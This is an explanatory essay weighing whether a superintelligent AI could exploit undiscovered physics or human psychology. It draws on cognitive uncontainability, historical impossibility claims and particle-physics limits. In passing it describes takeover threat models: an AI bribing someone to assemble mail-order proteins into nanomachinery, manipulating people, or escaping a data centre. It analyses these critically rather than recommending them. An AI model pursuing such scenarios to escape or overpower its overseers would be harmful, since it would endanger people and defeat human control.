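# Could a highly capable AI exploit unknown physical or psychological mechanisms?

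## What it means to use an unknown mechanism

Some arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence concern superintelligence, an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their proponents often add that a superintelligence could act through unknown mechanisms, meaning ways to cause an effect that no human currently knows would work. These might rely on physical effects or weaknesses of the human mind that scientists have not discovered. Critics answer that even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics, and that existing science is enough to exclude most such mechanisms. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "unknown mechanism" covers several that need quite different evidence.

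The usual illustration is an air conditioner. Suppose someone asks an eleventh-century builder, who has decent answers, how to cool a house. The historian Amanda Foreman describes Roman houses with cold-water pipes in the walls, Middle Eastern towers that funnelled breezes down to ground level and let hot air escape, and Chinese rotary fans, some of them water-powered by the Song era. A cleverer builder might improve on all of these, and the neighbours would see at once why the improvement worked.

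Suppose the builder now has an exact drawing of an air conditioner. A pump squeezes a vapour, which heats it. The hot vapour runs through an outdoor coil, where it gives up heat to the air and turns liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into an indoor coil, where the lower pressure makes it boil and become cold enough to draw heat out of the room. The builder could copy every line of the drawing and still have no reason to expect cold air, because nobody in the eleventh century knows how pressure and temperature are related, or how electricity could drive the pump. An explanation or ten minutes with a working machine would give the builder a reason to expect it.

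Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses this example to define strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable to an observer when it knows facts the observer lacks and can use them to form a strategy that the observer would not expect to work, even if shown it in advance. If *s* is the strategy, *K* is what the observer knows and *F* is the extra facts, then P(*s* works | *K*) is low and P(*s* works | *K* and *F*) is high.

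Whether a mechanism counts as unknown depends on the observer and the domain. If the builder learned about pressure, the air conditioner would no longer rely on a mechanism unknown to them. The agent also needs the means to carry out the strategy, such as metal to make a compressor. The mechanism need not be beyond human understanding. An eleventh-century adult could probably learn the relevant physics in an afternoon. Some writers suspect that a superintelligence could use mechanisms people could never understand, just as a chimpanzee could never understand an air conditioner, but that is a further claim, and the builder example does not support it.

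### Unpredictable moves, known rules

People often confuse this idea with Vingean unpredictability, the inability to predict an agent's exact moves because it is better than you at the task. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself. The standard example is IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, as the lecture notes *Chess and Informatics* record. If you could predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore lost the ability to foresee its moves when they made it better than any human player, though they still knew that it would try to win.

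Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this more precise with an imaginary chess opponent, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are then the same for both opponents, but you expect the games to go very differently. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you infer that it found a strength in the move that you had missed, and you expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, you attribute it to chance and expect to win sooner. So a person can be quite unsure which moves a superior player will make and still know a lot about how the game will turn out. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

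Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess argument into a short proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out a problem with this kind of reasoning. Someone who is bad at chess could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That would take far too long to be practical. The principle still holds as a claim about what people can predict unaided and in time to be useful, which is weaker than a proof that prediction is impossible.

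The chess example does not involve an unknown mechanism. Both players know the rules, and anyone who plays through the winning line to checkmate can see that it wins. Surprise also does not show that whoever caused it is smarter. Arbital points out that a program can be less competent than people overall and still baffle them by searching parts of a problem that they find hard to handle, and says that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. Such anecdotes are therefore poor evidence that an AI has found a mechanism nobody knew about.

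Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that people can work out perfect play, so a superintelligence confined to the nine squares can do no better than draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. But Arbital notes that every real game takes place in a much more complicated world, where a player might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. An analysis of the nine squares would not include that option.

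### Four different claims

Someone who says that a superintelligence could use mechanisms nobody knows may be making any of four claims, or several at once.

The boldest claim is that an AI could use new fundamental physics, meaning particles, forces or laws missing from present theory. Faster-than-light signalling would be an example. Relativity rules it out, so an AI could manage it only if relativity fails somewhere in a way that a machine could exploit. Such an AI would still obey the laws of nature. As one commenter on the 2025 post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* noted, nothing can violate the real laws, but the laws physicists have written down may not match them exactly. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that any remaining mismatch lies outside the conditions of everyday life.

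A second possibility is an undiscovered effect, which is a consequence of known laws that nobody has yet found or worked out. For example, the quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei, which physicists have had for about a century, presumably determines whether there is a material that carries electric current without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Nobody knows whether one exists because nobody can do the calculation for every candidate compound.

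An unknown mechanism can also depend on unknown facts about one particular system, such as a human brain, a lock or a piece of software. For example, someone who stares at a red patch for half a minute and then looks at a white wall will see a greenish patch that is not there. To predict this, you would need to know how human eyes and brains are put together as well as the general laws of physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky lists afterimages like this one, along with optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis, as signs that people understand their own brains very poorly. He does so in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

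The most modest claim is that an AI could combine known means in a surprising way. *Intelligence Is Not Magic* gives the example of Joaquín Guzmán, the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, whose business kept going while he was in prison. A commenter on the post explained that associates brought in suitcases of cash, prison workers took bribes and his brother ran the operation. These methods are all familiar, and a prison governor who saw the plan beforehand would have believed it could work, so the case does not meet the definition of strong uncontainability.

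Optimists and pessimists both appeal to this modest claim. *Intelligence Is Not Magic* treats human feats as a warning, because an AI could go much further by the same ordinary means. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* is more reassuring. It argues that a superintelligence running a paperclip business would rediscover economies of scale, cheap metals and factories close to their energy supply, and would beat a management consultant by doing familiar things faster and better. The two papers disagree about how far an agent can get by using familiar means extremely well, though they can agree entirely about the mechanisms.

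Evidence for one claim about unknown mechanisms often has no bearing on another. Yudkowsky argues that people in the thirteenth century (his version of the example) could not see why an air conditioner cools, and that people today understand brains poorly, so they should expect to lose to a superintelligence by methods whose workings they would not grasp. But an air conditioner depends on how fluids behave everywhere, while a method for manipulating someone would depend on facts about human brains. The conclusion about brains could be true even if physics were complete, and ignorance about brains is no evidence for new forces. Since the medieval observer lacked a theory of matter as well as knowledge of the particular effect, the air conditioner example cannot show which kind of ignorance still matters for people who have such a theory.

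### What "could" means

The word "could" is as ambiguous as "unknown". *Varieties of Modality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) opens with true sentences that each use "cannot" or an equivalent in a different sense. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would violate a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked.

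The transatlantic trip illustrates several grades of possibility. Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it. Crossing from London to New York in one millisecond is logically possible because the idea contains no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because light itself needs about nineteen milliseconds. Crossing in thirty milliseconds is slower than light, and particles in accelerators go faster than that, but it is hard to believe that any technology could ever move a passenger that fast and deliver them alive. Crossing in forty minutes looks achievable for some future rocket, but not for a particular traveller who has a few hundred pounds and must arrive by Friday. People who ask what an AI would be able to do to them are asking about this last grade, which is what a given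 agent can do in a given time with given resources.

In a passage quoted in the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light*, the physicist David Deutsch holds that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. His reason is that a permanent barrier to technology would itself be a regularity of nature, and so would belong among the laws. *The Philosophy of Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2013) proposes to express all fundamental science as a division between physical transformations that something can cause and those that nothing can. Deutsch would presumably classify the thirty-millisecond passenger as forbidden, by whatever laws determine how much acceleration living tissue can stand. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know whether a particular AI has the right knowledge for a given transformation or could get it by next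 year.

Yudkowsky's argument about nanotechnology, meaning machinery built to molecular precision, slides from one grade to the next. He begins with analyses of the minimum such machinery should be able to do, and describes their results as physically attainable. He ends with a single AI that emails DNA sequences to a company, has proteins sent back, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix them in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that builds everything else. If the analyses are right, they establish that the machinery is physically possible, and perhaps that some technology could eventually build it. They do not establish that it can be built starting from mail-order proteins, or that one AI could work out how without years of failed experiments. Yudkowsky points out that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the way proteins fold, and that they ask this less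 since AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts protein structures. His point is fair and removes one obstacle, but the other steps still need their own arguments.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a limit on a particular agent as a physical impossibility. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander describes a dispute between people who imagine AIs building nanomachines or transforming the economy in months and critics who suspect that such things are physically impossible. Neither feat obviously conflicts with a law of nature. The natural objections are that they would take too long or need materials and data that the AI would not have, and these objections depend on the particular AI and its resources.

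The speculators in Alexander's sketch reply that everything looks physically impossible to a dim enough mind. A chimpanzee might feel safe from humans up a tree, because it could never foresee ladders or helicopters. That is true, but it concerns another sense of "could", in which something is possible if the available evidence does not rule it out. The *Varieties of Modality* entry calls this epistemic possibility and notes that it varies with what a person knows. For all a medieval alchemist knew, some reagent might turn lead into gold, but none could, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei. Similarly, someone may be right that, for all anybody knows, a superintelligence could do a certain thing, even if it is impossible. The chimpanzee example shows that confident claims of impossibility can be wrong, but not which of today's claims are wrong.

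### The arguments on each side

Yampolskiy collects two standard arguments against strong uncontainability and two in its favour. The first argument against it is that people understand some domains very well. Chemists know reactions in such detail that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to make gold from lead with ordinary reagents, though it is unclear how many of the domains that matter are understood this well. The second is that undiscovered physics that allowed faster-than-light travel would make it harder to explain why no aliens have turned up. The first argument in favour is that people only partly understand some domains, especially human psychology, where earlier discoveries of ways to exploit it often came as a surprise and there may be more to find. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, so there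 is little reason to assume that the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe.

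## The argument from past surprises

The argument from the tenth century's failure to anticipate the twentieth has three premises when written out in full:

1. Every earlier generation was wrong about what people could do.
2. Whenever one group understood the world better than another, it used means that the other could not have foreseen.
3. Nothing marks the present generation as an exception.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence will have means that people today cannot foresee. This is an induction from past cases, so it is only as strong as those cases and their similarity to the case of superintelligence.

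### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known recent version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They guess that a superintelligence would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible" against people. They say this is what has usually happened when groups with different levels of technology met, and compare it to the Aztecs facing guns.

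The book makes several more such comparisons. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes one in which a cavalry regiment from 1825 faces a modern army. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* (Quirk) mentions an ancient blacksmith who learns to build a refrigerator. The Astral Codex Ten review of the book quotes a parable set two million years ago, in which gods compete through the species they sponsor. The hominid-god predicts that its apes will one day walk on the Moon, and the redwood-god objects that it can't see where the animal's metabolism would make the rocket fuel.

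The redwood-god has checked one way of getting rocket fuel, found it hopeless, and concluded that there is no other. People do make that mistake, but a parable can't show how often. The Spectator's review *The end is nigh* notes that sceptics in the book's stories tend to scoff shortly before they die horribly, but a writer can make any character's scepticism turn out to be wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that the exact technology a superintelligence would use is hard to predict. They say it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would end up close to the physical limits. They also accept, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* from the same supplement, that people can sometimes predict far ahead. They write that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next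 century's inventions but would not have been helpless.

Their example of successful foresight is a 1959 lecture on miniaturisation by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman allowed a hundred atoms for each bit of information and calculated that all the books in the world would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA already stores a bit in about fifty atoms. A two-terabyte memory card now holds about a fifty-seventh as much information, in a storage element nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube. The premise that every generation was wrong is therefore too broad, since at most every generation was wrong about some things.

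### Impossibility claims that failed, and some that held

The evidence for that premise consists mostly of famous errors. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from its heat. He assumed that the planet began as a solid ball at one high temperature and then cooled from the surface by conduction. As the cooling works its way inward, the rise in temperature with depth becomes gentler, so the present gradient shows how long the cooling has lasted:

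*t* = *T*² / (π κ *G*²)

*T* is the starting temperature relative to the surface, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and *G* is the temperature gradient near the surface. Kelvin used about 3,900 degrees Celsius for *T*, 1.2 millionths of a square metre per second for κ and 36 degrees per kilometre for *G*, which gives an age of roughly 98 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years and later narrowed it to 20 to 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

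Kelvin's 1862 estimate of the Earth's age was too low mainly because he made a wrong assumption about how heat moves inside the Earth. In 1895, a year before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through its deep interior than through its crust. Popular accounts instead blame radioactivity, which heats the rock and which nobody knew about in 1862, but Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter found in 2007 that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model hardly changes the answer.

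Kelvin's estimate for the Sun is a better example of new physics. He argued that the Sun could not keep shining for many million years more "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation", and there was such a source, nuclear fusion.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. An occasional hit released more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, and he was right that this method would always use more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going. Uranium turned out to behave in roughly this way,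 which neither Rutherford nor anyone else knew in 1933. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted such errors into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). A failure of imagination is not allowing for vital facts that are still undiscovered, and Rutherford is one of Clarke's examples. A failure of nerve happens when people have all the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. Here Clarke cites A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who argued in 1926 that no rocket could reach the Moon. He pointed out that nitroglycerine contains less than 1,500 calories per gram, while a gram of anything needs about 15,000 to escape the Earth. But a rocket burns much of its fuel low down and leaves the exhaust behind, so the fuel doesn't have to carry itself all the way. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant equation in 1903.

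Past surprises are evidence for unknown mechanisms only when they were failures of imagination. Doubting a moon rocket in 1926 was a failure of nerve, because engineers could have looked at the plans and seen why it should work. Kelvin said in April 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful, twenty months before the Wright brothers flew. That was also mostly a failure of nerve, since birds already showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

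Other impossibility claims have lasted. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, and nobody has built a working one since. In 1851 Kelvin ruled out a subtler kind, such as a ship that runs on heat drawn from the sea with nothing colder to release it into, and his claim still holds. Nobody has turned one element into another by chemical means, but physicists do it routinely in reactors and accelerators. A nineteenth-century chemist who called it impossible was therefore right only if the claim was limited to chemistry.

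The claims that lasted tend to limit what any mechanism can do, while the ones that failed tend to cover only known mechanisms. Conservation of energy constrains every machine, whatever is inside it, and people have tested it under a huge range of conditions. Rutherford considered the methods he knew of and found none good enough. The astronomer Simon Newcomb thought he had shown that practical long-distance flight was impossible, but his argument covered only "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force".

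Sometimes the physics is sound but a claim that something is impossible depends on an assumption about what people want. The physicist Edward Purcell dismissed interstellar travel using elementary mechanics, but Phoenix (2015) disputes his assumptions in *The Cereal Box*. To reach speed *v* from rest, or to stop again, a rocket with a perfect matter-antimatter engine must reduce its mass by a factor of √((1 + *v*/*c*)/(1 − *v*/*c*)), where *c* is the speed of light. At 99 per cent of light speed the factor is about 14. A return trip needs four such changes of speed, so the rocket must start with about 40,000 times its final mass. At a tenth of light speed, it must start with only about 1.5 times its final mass, though the trip takes much longer.

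### What lists of famous errors leave out

Robert Heinlein wrote in a 1951 novel (quoted by the Idaho National Laboratory) that one could write the history of science backwards by collecting authorities' solemn statements about what could never happen. People who collect such statements usually keep only the false ones, so we can't tell from a list of fifty errors whether experts were wrong in fifty cases out of sixty or fifty out of fifty thousand. Kelvin is a favourite example. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote his 1903 view that living things involve a "vital principle" beyond ordinary physics and chemistry. Such lists leave out his claim about heat engines because it was right.

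Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, answers the book's examples of ignored dangers with predicted catastrophes that never happened, from Malthus's population disaster to Y2K. He includes Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. The Astral Codex Ten review likewise criticizes people who treat one failed prediction as proof that all predictions fail.

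There is also a bias in the other direction. When experts call something impossible, fewer people try it, so some false claims of impossibility may have survived only because nobody tested them.

Nobody seems to have systematically counted claims that something was impossible and checked how they turned out. This would be hard because someone would first have to decide which offhand remarks qualify. The closest studies score predictions that something *would* happen. Richard Albright (2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. His judges decided that fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. This shows that informed people often expect too much from technology as well as too little, but not how often they wrongly call something impossible.

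### The same brains, a thousand years apart

Human brains evolved very little between the tenth century and the twentieth. The mathematician Ibn al-Haytham, born in about 965, transformed the study of optics, and there is no reason to think he was less intelligent than the engineers who designed the first air conditioners. But they had several more centuries of recorded knowledge and better instruments. With the air pump, for example, Robert Boyle studied pressure in the seventeenth century, and William Cullen made ice in the eighteenth by boiling ether in a partial vacuum.

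So the comparison between centuries shows what a lead in knowledge can do. It isn't direct evidence about a lead in intelligence.

People who fear superintelligence can argue that this strengthens their case. If a difference in knowledge alone can make people with equal brains baffling to each other, a better brain with more knowledge should be more baffling still. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* that brains good for chipping handaxes also turned out to be good for inventing nuclear reactors, so general intelligence produced the knowledge. They also expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it could do a thousand years of human thinking in about five weeks.

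Sceptics can reply that people spent the thousand years grinding lenses, building pumps and running experiments that failed, as well as thinking. A new AI would start with roughly what humanity already knows, and would have to build up a lead in knowledge before it resembled someone in the twentieth century looking back at the tenth. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some predictions require real-world experiments, but the two expect the delay to be no great hindrance. The disagreement is over how much of the thousand years was thinking time, and the historical comparison alone can't settle it.

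Guns and horses were new to the Aztecs, who still drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital in June 1520. He took it the following year with the help of a very large number of local allies. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* attributes his success to timing and alliances with discontented subject peoples, and the Aztecs understood alliances. Smallpox also killed a great many of the defenders, but neither side knew how it worked, so the Spanish did not owe that advantage to superior understanding.

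The case may still serve as a warning about what attackers can do with a fairly modest technical advantage and political skill, since a few hundred men helped to bring down an empire. But the side with better weapons does not always win. Norse settlers took iron weapons to North America in about 1000 and soon left, partly because of attacks by the people who already lived there, according to the sagas.

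### Whether the present generation is an exception

In his 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed once-successful scientific theories that scientists now reject. Chemists had explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and physicists had explained heat as a fluid called caloric and light as waves in an ether. Philosophers usually read the list as a pessimistic induction, which holds that successful theories have usually turned out false, so today's probably will too. Laudan estimated that one could find half a dozen such failures for every past success that had survived, but he hand-picked his examples.

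Moti Mizrahi later took random samples of theories from reference works and found that scientists still accepted most of them, although reference works presumably underrepresent abandoned theories. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out in 2011 that science has grown exponentially and at least four-fifths of all scientific work dates from after 1950. Laudan's examples are mostly much older, so they come from a small and unrepresentative part of the record. This gives some reason to treat the present as different, but the best theories of the last few decades have had less time to fail.

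Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) makes a version of this argument that fits unknown mechanisms better, because it is about the limits of theorists. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated every rival they can think of. This works only if the true theory is among those they considered, and Stanford argues that it repeatedly wasn't. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because they grew from a shared line of hereditary material. That idea fitted the evidence of the day about as well as his own did.

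If Stanford is right, present-day scientists have probably overlooked some true theories too. Isaac Asimov's essay *The Relativity of Wrong* addresses how much a new theory could change. He wrote it in reply to a student of literature who had told him that every century thinks it understands the universe and every century is wrong. He argued that some errors are much smaller than others. A flat Earth's surface would curve by zero inches per mile, and a perfect sphere of the right size would curve by about 8 inches. The Earth is slightly flattened at the poles, so the true figure varies from 7.973 to 8.027 inches. The flat and spherical theories were both wrong, but discovering the flattening gave no reason to doubt that the Earth is roughly spherical.

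Successful new theories in physics have generally matched the well-tested predictions of the theories they replaced closely. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, has to give nearly the same answers as Newton's wherever astronomers had already checked Newton's carefully. Within a well-tested range, any surprise can be only about as large as the measurement error. This is a good reason to trust that perpetual motion is impossible, even if physicists later revise their fundamental theories.

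However, Asimov's reply is a defense of old predictions, which most new technology doesn't contradict. Thermodynamics gave people a new way to cool a house without refuting the old belief that shade and running water cool it. Quantum mechanics made it possible to design transistors but barely changed predictions of a cannonball's flight. Someone could accept everything Asimov says and still expect to be astonished by machines that depend on conditions nobody has tested, or on known laws in arrangements nobody has thought of.

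### Surprise somewhere

The past therefore supports expecting some surprise much better than it supports expecting any particular one. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that there are a hundred fields in which a superintelligence might find an unknown mechanism, and that each has an independent 3 per cent chance of containing one. The chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, but the chance of a surprise in any field chosen beforehand is still 3 per cent. Although real fields are neither independent nor equally promising, confidence that some field contains a surprise doesn't justify the same confidence about a particular field.

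This helps whoever can choose the field. Quirk warns that readers who fix on one implausible scenario may forget that an AI could have many routes to victory and needs only one. That is a fair answer to someone who dismisses the risk after refuting a single scenario. But an unknown route must also be usable. A new effect in the core of a neutron star would surprise physicists, but it wouldn't help a program escape from a data centre.

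Yudkowsky and Soares might say that they don't need to name the field. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human. But Stockfish, like Deep Blue, wins under rules that both players know. If a superintelligence would win the same way, it doesn't need unknown mechanisms, and the record of past surprises adds little to the case for fearing it.

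The record of past surprises also can't replace evidence about a particular field. Engineers who want to isolate a computer need to know what its circuits could transmit and what its operators could be persuaded to do. They can't learn much about either from the fact that Ibn al-Haytham didn't know about refrigeration.

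## Whether undiscovered forces or particles could be put to use

Physicists have spent decades looking for new forces and particles, which gives us direct evidence about them. The record of past surprises, by contrast, is a poor guide to any one field. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that these searches have been thorough enough to show that the laws of physics underlying everyday life are completely known. If he is right, even a highly capable AI would have no unknown forces to exploit when working with ordinary matter at ordinary energies.

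The laws he means are those of the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The Standard Model covers the known particles, such as electrons and the quarks inside protons, and every known force except gravity. Frank Wilczek, the physicist who named the Core Theory, writes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that its equations have been tested more accurately and under more extreme conditions than chemistry, biology or engineering require. The Core Theory can include gravity because physicists have a quantum theory of gravity that works at ordinary energies, as *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) explains, although nobody has a complete one.

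Carroll limits his claim to the everyday-life regime, his name for the energies, densities and temperatures that people ordinarily meet. He includes sunlight, and therefore the nuclear reactions that produce it, but leaves out black holes, neutron stars and the early universe. His argument has six steps:

1. The laws underlying everyday life probably take the form of an effective field theory.
2. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, and it agrees with all the experimental data from the everyday-life regime.
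3. A theory of this kind could be wrong in only two ways. The known fields might behave differently from what it predicts, or there might be extra fields.
4. If the known fields behaved differently enough to matter, that would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments also constrain it.
5. Experiments show that any extra fields must involve particles that are too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter.
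6. So there is good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

A field is something that has a value at every point in space, and a particle is a small bundle of energy in a field. New particles and forces would both come from undiscovered fields.

### How a theory can indicate its own limits

A naval architect can calculate how a hull will move through water from the water's density and viscosity, without knowing that water consists of molecules. Those two measured numbers already account for everything about the molecules that affects the ship. An effective field theory treats unknown particles in much the same way. It is accurate up to some energy scale, which can be estimated from the theory itself.

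Burgess, in *Introduction to Effective Field Theory*, works through an imaginary world with two kinds of particle, a light one of mass *m* and a much heavier one of mass *M*. When two light particles collide at low energy, they can't produce a heavy one, but its existence still affects how strongly they scatter:

strength ≈ −*g* + 3*μ*²/*M*² + 4*μ*²*m*²/*M*⁴ + …

Here *g* is the strength of the light particles' own interaction, and *μ* sets how strongly they couple to the heavy one. Physicists in that world who didn't know about the heavy particle could still measure the total strength and use it to predict other low-energy collisions very accurately. Their errors would shrink rapidly as *M* grew.

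In the same way, physicists can add extra terms to the Core Theory to represent all unknown physics. At an energy *E* per particle, each term changes a prediction by very roughly (*E*/Λ)ⁿ, where Λ is the energy at which the unknown physics becomes important and *n* is at least 1. The terms are negligible while *E* is far below Λ. As *E* approaches Λ, they all become large and the theory stops being useful.

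Physicists have predicted new physics before by finding the energy at which an existing theory fails. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, was accurate at low energies, but its formulas gave impossible probabilities at a few hundred billion electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a one-volt battery.) Physicists inferred that something new had to appear below that energy. In 1983, experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W boson, the particle responsible for beta decay, which has a mass of about 80 billion electronvolts.

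Carroll points out that nobody could have told from Newton's law of gravity itself where it would fail. It turned out to fail where gravity is strong, so it doesn't fully account for a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. But it could equally have failed where gravity is very weak, for fast objects, or for antimatter. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence against the Core Theory than it looks, because physicists have reason to expect the Core Theory to fail at high energies rather than just anywhere.

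Carroll compares the energies of everyday processes with the energies that accelerators have explored:

| Process or limit | Energy per particle, in electronvolts |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 18 million |
| Carroll's generous ceiling for everyday life | 1 billion |
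| Energy up to which accelerators have tested the Core Theory | 100 billion |

The energy that matters here is the energy per particle, not the total energy of the object. Each proton in a bullet carries very little energy, even though the bullet can kill somebody. At 10 electronvolts, which is typical of chemistry, the formula above limits the effect of unknown physics to at most about one part in ten billion. At Carroll's ceiling, the effect could be as much as one part in a hundred, so the limit is much looser for nuclear processes than for chemical ones.

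### Why a useful particle would already have turned up

Carroll's main argument against the existence of an undiscovered field uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory that links two different-looking processes. Suppose an unknown particle X can deflect electrons. The formula for X bouncing off an electron also gives the chance that an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, will annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X. Physicists get from one process to the other by replacing an incoming particle with an outgoing antiparticle. So if X noticeably affects ordinary matter, particle colliders with enough energy should be able to make it.

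X might escape from the collider without leaving a track, but it would still affect the Z boson, a heavy particle that decays almost immediately. If the Z could also decay into X, it would decay even faster, and its measured mass would be more spread out. Experimenters at CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider measured this spread and used it to count the kinds of light, invisible particle that the Z can produce. The three known neutrinos should give a count of 3, and the measured count was 2.9840 ± 0.0082. According to Carroll, this excludes any unknown particle that is lighter than about 40 billion electronvolts and interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do.

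Neutrinos have almost no effect on people. About ten trillion pass through every square centimetre near the Earth each second, yet only about one will interact with an atom in a typical person's body in a lifetime. A particle would have to interact far more strongly than neutrinos do to be of much use.

A particle heavier than about 100 billion electronvolts could be out of reach of present colliders. But if such particles were drifting through space, their total mass could not exceed that of dark matter, because astronomers would have noticed the extra gravity. If each had a mass of a trillion electronvolts, there could be at most about one for every three litres of space in the Solar System.

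### Forces that add up

A new force could also be too weak to detect between individual particles but strong enough to matter between large objects, as gravity is. Nobody has detected a single graviton, the particle that presumably carries gravity, but the combined pull of all the Earth's matter holds people to the ground.

Physicists look for such a force by checking whether gravity departs from Newton's law at short distances. They usually write the energy of two masses a distance *r* apart as

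*V* = −(*G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*) × (1 + α e^(−*r*/λ))

where α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity and λ is its range. Many of the best experiments use a torsion balance, which is a weight hanging from a thin fibre that twists if another mass pulls on it.

The data that Carroll uses limit any new force to less than the strength of gravity at ranges above a tenth of a millimetre, and to less than a thousandth of it above a millimetre. Gravity is so weak between small objects that two people standing a metre apart attract each other with a force about equal to the weight of a grain of fine sand. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) gives a newer limit of about one ten-thousandth of gravity's strength at ranges of a few centimetres. A group at the University of Washington has tested gravity between surfaces only 52 micrometres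 apart.

The limits are much looser at shorter distances. At a range of one micrometre, Carroll's data allow a force a billion times stronger than gravity. Because gravity between particles is so weak, that force would still be only about 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism. If it acted between two specks of dust, each a micrometre across and carrying a single stray electron, the electric force between them would be a few thousand times larger. Carroll also points out that electric forces drown out new forces at these distances, so the new forces are hard to detect and could hardly affect anything.

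### Turning lead into gold

Turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents is the standard example of something that no amount of intelligence could achieve. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so three must be removed. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons of atoms, which takes or releases a few electronvolts per atom. Removing just one proton from the most common kind of lead nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts.

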